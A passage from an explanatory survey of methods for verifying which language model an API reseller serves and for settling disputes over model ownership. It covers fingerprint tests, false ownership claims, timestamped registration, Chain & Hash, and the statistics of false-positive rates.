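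Matches can also mislead. LLMmap matched all three services' listings for Gemini 2.5 Flash to that model, yet they answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the official service. Either LLMmap missed a substitution, or the services ran the right model in a way that made its answers much worse. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that a mismatch doesn't show that the seller meant to deceive.

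### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

KBF asks about obscure numerical facts. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. In between are facts for which a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often give different answers. The tester collects such questions from the official service and measures how often the genuine model disagrees with its own earlier answers. From this, the tester calculates p₀, a cautious upper limit on its disagreement rate. If a reseller's model gives n usable answers and k of them disagree with the stored ones, the probability of at least that many disagreements from the genuine model is at most

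p = P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀).

KBF flags the listing if p is below 0.05. Like the 16-question example, this calculation treats the questions as independent.

In tests on 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions that a reseller might make to save money or get easier access. It also flagged 7 of 28 listings on six real platforms, though two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were for Claude models. On one platform, answers from the listing for Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored answers 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for the genuine model. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, because it shows that the answers differ but not why.

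Some services return only the action a model takes, such as opening a calendar, and not its text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tool a model chooses when several would do the same job. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When the prompts included a provider's instructions, it wrongly flagged genuine models 7 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of the answers.

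Model Equality Testing flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama listings in an earlier audit. Some of those may have been genuine models with added instructions. The test has a high false-alarm rate on such models, although that rate comes from tests on only five models.

A reseller can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. In simulations, two rounds of KBF questions detected this 95 per cent of the time once the reseller diverted a large enough share of requests to a budget model. That threshold ranged from 15 to 34 per cent, depending on the models involved. For substitutes closer in quality to the advertised model, it ranged from 22 to 55 per cent.

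In these simulations, the reseller chooses at random which requests to divert. But a reseller who recognised the test questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. KBF makes this harder by generating new questions that resemble ordinary requests, but Fang and colleagues offer no guarantee against a reseller who can recognise them all.

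## Can ownership of a model be claimed falsely?

An accuser can sometimes make an unrelated model look like a copy of their own, even without access to it. If the accuser must register their ownership test with a trusted party before the other model exists, they can't fit the test to that model, but they can still register one that would identify most models as copies. To catch that, a judge has to run the same test on models known to be unrelated.

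### Choosing the test after seeing the model

The false-positive rate of an ownership test is valid only if the questions were chosen in advance. Suppose a test wrongly matches one unrelated model in 1,000. An accuser who privately tries 5,000 sets of questions on a rival's unrelated model can expect about five false matches, and could then show a court just one of them.

Some tests leave a false claimant so much freedom that they don't have to search. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents SimPrint, which asks a model 192 ordinary questions with two possible answers each. A secret key determines which answer to each question counts as 0 and which as 1, and the bits encode the owner's identifier. A model that answered at random would produce a given identifier with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³³. But a claimant who chooses the key after seeing the answers can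 label them to produce any identifier. SimPrint's error-correcting code doesn't prevent this, because answers labelled this way contain no errors.

Comparisons of weights can have the same weakness. HuRef's result depends on which tokens the examiner uses. *SELF* (2025) found that specially chosen tokens made Qwen1.5-7B look highly similar to Llama 2 7B, an unrelated model, even though neither had been altered.

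### False claims prepared in advance

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied accusers who have to commit early. It surveyed 16 ownership schemes, 11 based on embedded fingerprints and five on intrinsic ones. In each scheme, the owner registers a set of inputs, and a judge checks whether the suspect model responds to them as a copy would.

The experiments covered six of the schemes, applied to image classifiers. The accuser had to register a timestamped claim before the suspect model existed, and so could not query or inspect it, but had data similar to what the model's developer would use.

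The false claims exploited a known weakness of classifiers. A slight change that makes one classifier mislabel a picture often makes separately trained ones mislabel it too. A dishonest accuser therefore registers mistakes that many models will make, instead of the mistakes peculiar to their own model that an honest owner would register.

The table shows results for five schemes on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The two models had different designs and learned from separate halves of the dataset. The strictest threshold is the lowest score of any genuine copy, and the middle one averages the scores of copies and unrelated models.

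| Scheme | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold | Matches in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| EWE | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Li | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Lukas | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

With the middle threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible, false claims succeeded against all six schemes, though the sixth, dataset inference, uses a different measure. With the strictest threshold, 100 per cent, Li's scheme resisted false claims on both CIFAR-10 and a set of ImageNet pictures, while DAWN resisted them only in the case shown here. But that threshold is hardly practical, because a thief could escape it by changing a single answer.

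The researchers also made false claims against the commercial model behind Amazon's Rekognition service, without knowing its design or training data. The model gave about 68 per cent of the expected answers, above the strictest threshold for all five schemes in the table. That task had only two labels, so agreement was easier to produce than with CIFAR-10's ten. Shared mistakes should be harder to engineer in language models, which can respond in far more ways than a classifier, but the study didn't test any language models.

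*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested false claims against three other methods, which compare patterns in two models' outputs, and had mixed results. The false claims used inputs so easy that most models give the same confident answer. With ModelDiff, the distance between unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093 on pictures of dogs, below the average of 0.108 for genuine copies. With Zest, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the copies' 0.095. The third method, SAC, could barely distinguish copies from unrelated models even without an attack.

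### Registering before release

An owner can show that they didn't fit a test to a rival's model by registering it before the rival's model appears. In Hong and colleagues' protocol, the owner computes

c = H(w ‖ κ ‖ s),

where H is a cryptographic hash, w identifies the owner, κ is the secret key, s is a random number, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. The owner deposits c with a timestamping service before releasing the model. In a dispute, the owner reveals w, κ and s. The judge recomputes c, checks that its date precedes the disputed deployment, and only then questions the suspect model. Nobody can feasibly find another key that gives the same c, and c doesn't reveal the questions to a host who might block them.

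This blocks keys chosen after the fact, but not the false claims that Liu and colleagues tested, which met the same requirement.

The timestamp can also settle competing claims. If a thief fine-tunes a second fingerprint into a stolen model, both the thief and the owner can show that their fingerprints are present. The protocol in *Collapsed Generation* gives priority to the earlier registration. This protects an owner who registers before the thief, but favours the thief if the owner registers later or never does. Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp when they wrote.

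An owner who registered too late may still have evidence, because the thief's version contains both fingerprints and the original contains only the owner's. Xiong and colleagues added five new fingerprints to models that already had an iSeal fingerprint, and the iSeal fingerprint remained detectable in all four models tested. They conclude that whoever adds a fingerprint later can claim only the altered version. But the judge has to know which version is the original, and a model that leaks before its release, as miqu-1-70b did, may have no earlier public copy.

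### Tying the answers to the questions

Chain & Hash prevents an accuser from choosing the expected answers. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe the following steps:

1. The owner writes a set Q of k questions, ten in the standard test. They can be strings of random tokens or sensible but unusual questions.
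2. The owner fixes a list R of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question qᵢ, the owner computes Hᵢ = H(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R), a hash of that question together with the complete set of questions and the list of answers.
4. The last byte of Hᵢ, a number from 0 to 255, selects the answer to that question.
5. The owner fine-tunes the model to give the selected answers, and includes ordinary examples to preserve its normal behaviour.
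6. To prove ownership, the owner reveals the questions, the list and the hash function. Anyone can then recompute the answers and put the questions to the suspect model.

An accuser making a false claim would look for questions to which a rival's model already gives the selected answers. The accuser can't collect these matches one at a time, because every question is part of every hash, so replacing one that doesn't match also changes the answers selected for the other nine.

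If each answer has a 1 in 256 chance of matching, the probability that all k match is

(1/256)ᵏ,

or 1 in 65,536 for two questions and about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ for ten. The actual rule is much more lenient and requires only two matches out of ten. At the same odds per question, an unrelated model would pass with probability

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 · (1/256) · (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.0007,

or about 1 in 1,500. Russinovich and colleagues use odds of 1 in 1,000 per question, because a model can also give answers that aren't on the list. That reduces the false-positive rate to about 1 in 22,000. The table extends their calculation to other thresholds.

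| Matches required out of ten | Unrelated model passes | Copy giving each answer 90% of the time passes | Copy giving each answer 20% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | over 99.99% | 62% |
| 3 | 1 in 8.4 million | over 99.99% | 32% |
| 5 | 1 in 4 trillion | 99.99% | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 35% | almost never |

Requiring five matches would protect innocent developers far better and barely reduce detection of intact copies. The lower threshold helps when a host paraphrases the model's answers, which left only two of ten fingerprints detectable in one test. But odds of 1 in 22,000 are reassuring only if the accuser gets a single set of questions. An accuser who can discard sets that fail gets many chances, so registration in advance is still necessary even with the hash.

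The hash also contains neither the owner's name nor a date, so anyone who learned the questions could present them as their own. A thief can still fine-tune a stolen model on a new set of questions. Russinovich and colleagues would resolve the resulting ownership dispute in favour of whoever can show a valid fingerprint in the earliest public version of the model.

### Letting a judge run the test

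A judge can check whether the accuser's test inputs match too many models. Liu and colleagues propose that the judge train several unrelated models and reject the claim if the inputs also identify these models as stolen. This wouldn't catch inputs fitted to one particular model, so the judge still needs timestamps. An accuser who could file repeated claims might also learn enough about the judge's models to evade the check, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them.

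The judge could instead generate the questions, as in iSeal, which leaves the accuser much less to manipulate. With an intrinsic fingerprint, the judge needs to do this only when a dispute arises, but an owner who embeds a fingerprint must involve the judge before each release. The approach doesn't work for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data, or for DAWN, which takes its inputs from customers' queries. It also requires a judge whom both sides trust, and Shao and colleagues note that the law has no mature provisions for this role.

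A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the procedure would be less useful. For embedded fingerprints, it can't show that the accuser chose the initial inputs honestly. For intrinsic fingerprints, it would have to cover the training of the accuser's entire model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

They tested only one remedy, in which developers train their own models on deliberately altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, this cut the matches in a false claim from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, which would still exceed the middle threshold for Adi's scheme. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. The untested judge-based remedies may work better.

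*FIT-Print* narrows what counts as a match. The owner chooses a target pattern and adjusts the test inputs until their model produces it. A suspect model must then reproduce that pattern, not just give outputs similar to those of the owner's model. Shao and colleagues report that this blocked every false claim in their tests and caused no false alarms on unrelated models.

### Matches without any cheating

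Models can match without copying because their developers used similar data. Dataset inference treats a model as stolen if it appears to have learned from the owner's training set. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with an honest accuser, an independently trained model scored as high as 90 per cent, while one genuine copy scored only 72.8 per cent. Any threshold low enough to flag that copy would also flag the independent model.

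Shared ancestry can also confuse ownership claims, because if two companies fine-tune the same open model, both results inherit its quirks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared models' mistakes about obscure facts. When two models with shared weights both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 30 to 55 per cent of the time, while independently trained models almost never did. Some comparisons used as few as seven shared failures, so the study treats individual results as suggestive.

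An examiner who suspects that the two models share an ancestor can run the test on the ancestor too. If the ancestor also passes, the match doesn't show that the suspect derives from the accuser's version. SimPrint needs this check because the original model already gives about half of the registered answers. The odds of 2 × 10⁻³³ assume independent, random answers, so they don't apply to related models.

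Models from the same family can also be hard to tell apart by their answers. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), classifiers trained to distinguish pairs of such models separated some pairs easily but did only modestly better than guessing on others. A similar design can also help a dishonest accuser. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests of EWE, the match rate rose from 69.3 to 100 per cent when the two models had the same design.

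### How many unrelated models have researchers tested?

A fingerprint is unique if unrelated models don't match it. Uniqueness often conflicts with robustness. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) explains this conflict for classifiers. An input close to the boundary between two categories is specific to one model, but it can stop working as a fingerprint if that model changes slightly. An input farther from the boundary survives more changes but is more likely to match other models. Researchers can't test a fingerprint against every possible unrelated model, so they use a limited collection.

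The collections are fairly large for small models, which take little compute to train. *IrisFP* used 120 independently trained classifiers and 120 modified copies for each protected model. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used 100 unrelated models and 91 copies for each of five tasks. The probability that a random copy scores higher than a random unrelated model ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 for IrisFP and from 0.80 to 0.98 for LiteGuard. At 0.85, the unrelated model scores higher about 15 per cent of the time.

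Tests on language models often involve fewer independent models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight and found an average similarity below 0.01. Russinovich and colleagues measured accidental matches on four models before adding fingerprints to them. *Stemma* (2026) used 672 unrelated pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same 14 source models. It reports how many copies each method finds at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, because false accusations can have serious legal and reputational consequences.

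The choice of unrelated models matters as well as their number. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) calculates its false-positive rate on models derived from other base models. This test suits the owner of a base model, but not a company that wants to prove that a rival copied its fine-tuned version, since the rival may have fine-tuned the same base model itself.

Even a perfect result on a small collection leaves considerable uncertainty. If a test wrongly matches none of n independent models chosen at random, the 95 per cent upper limit on its false-positive rate is

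1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test on eight unrelated models produces no false matches, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 120 models, the upper limit falls to 2.5 per cent. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 unrelated models with no false matches.
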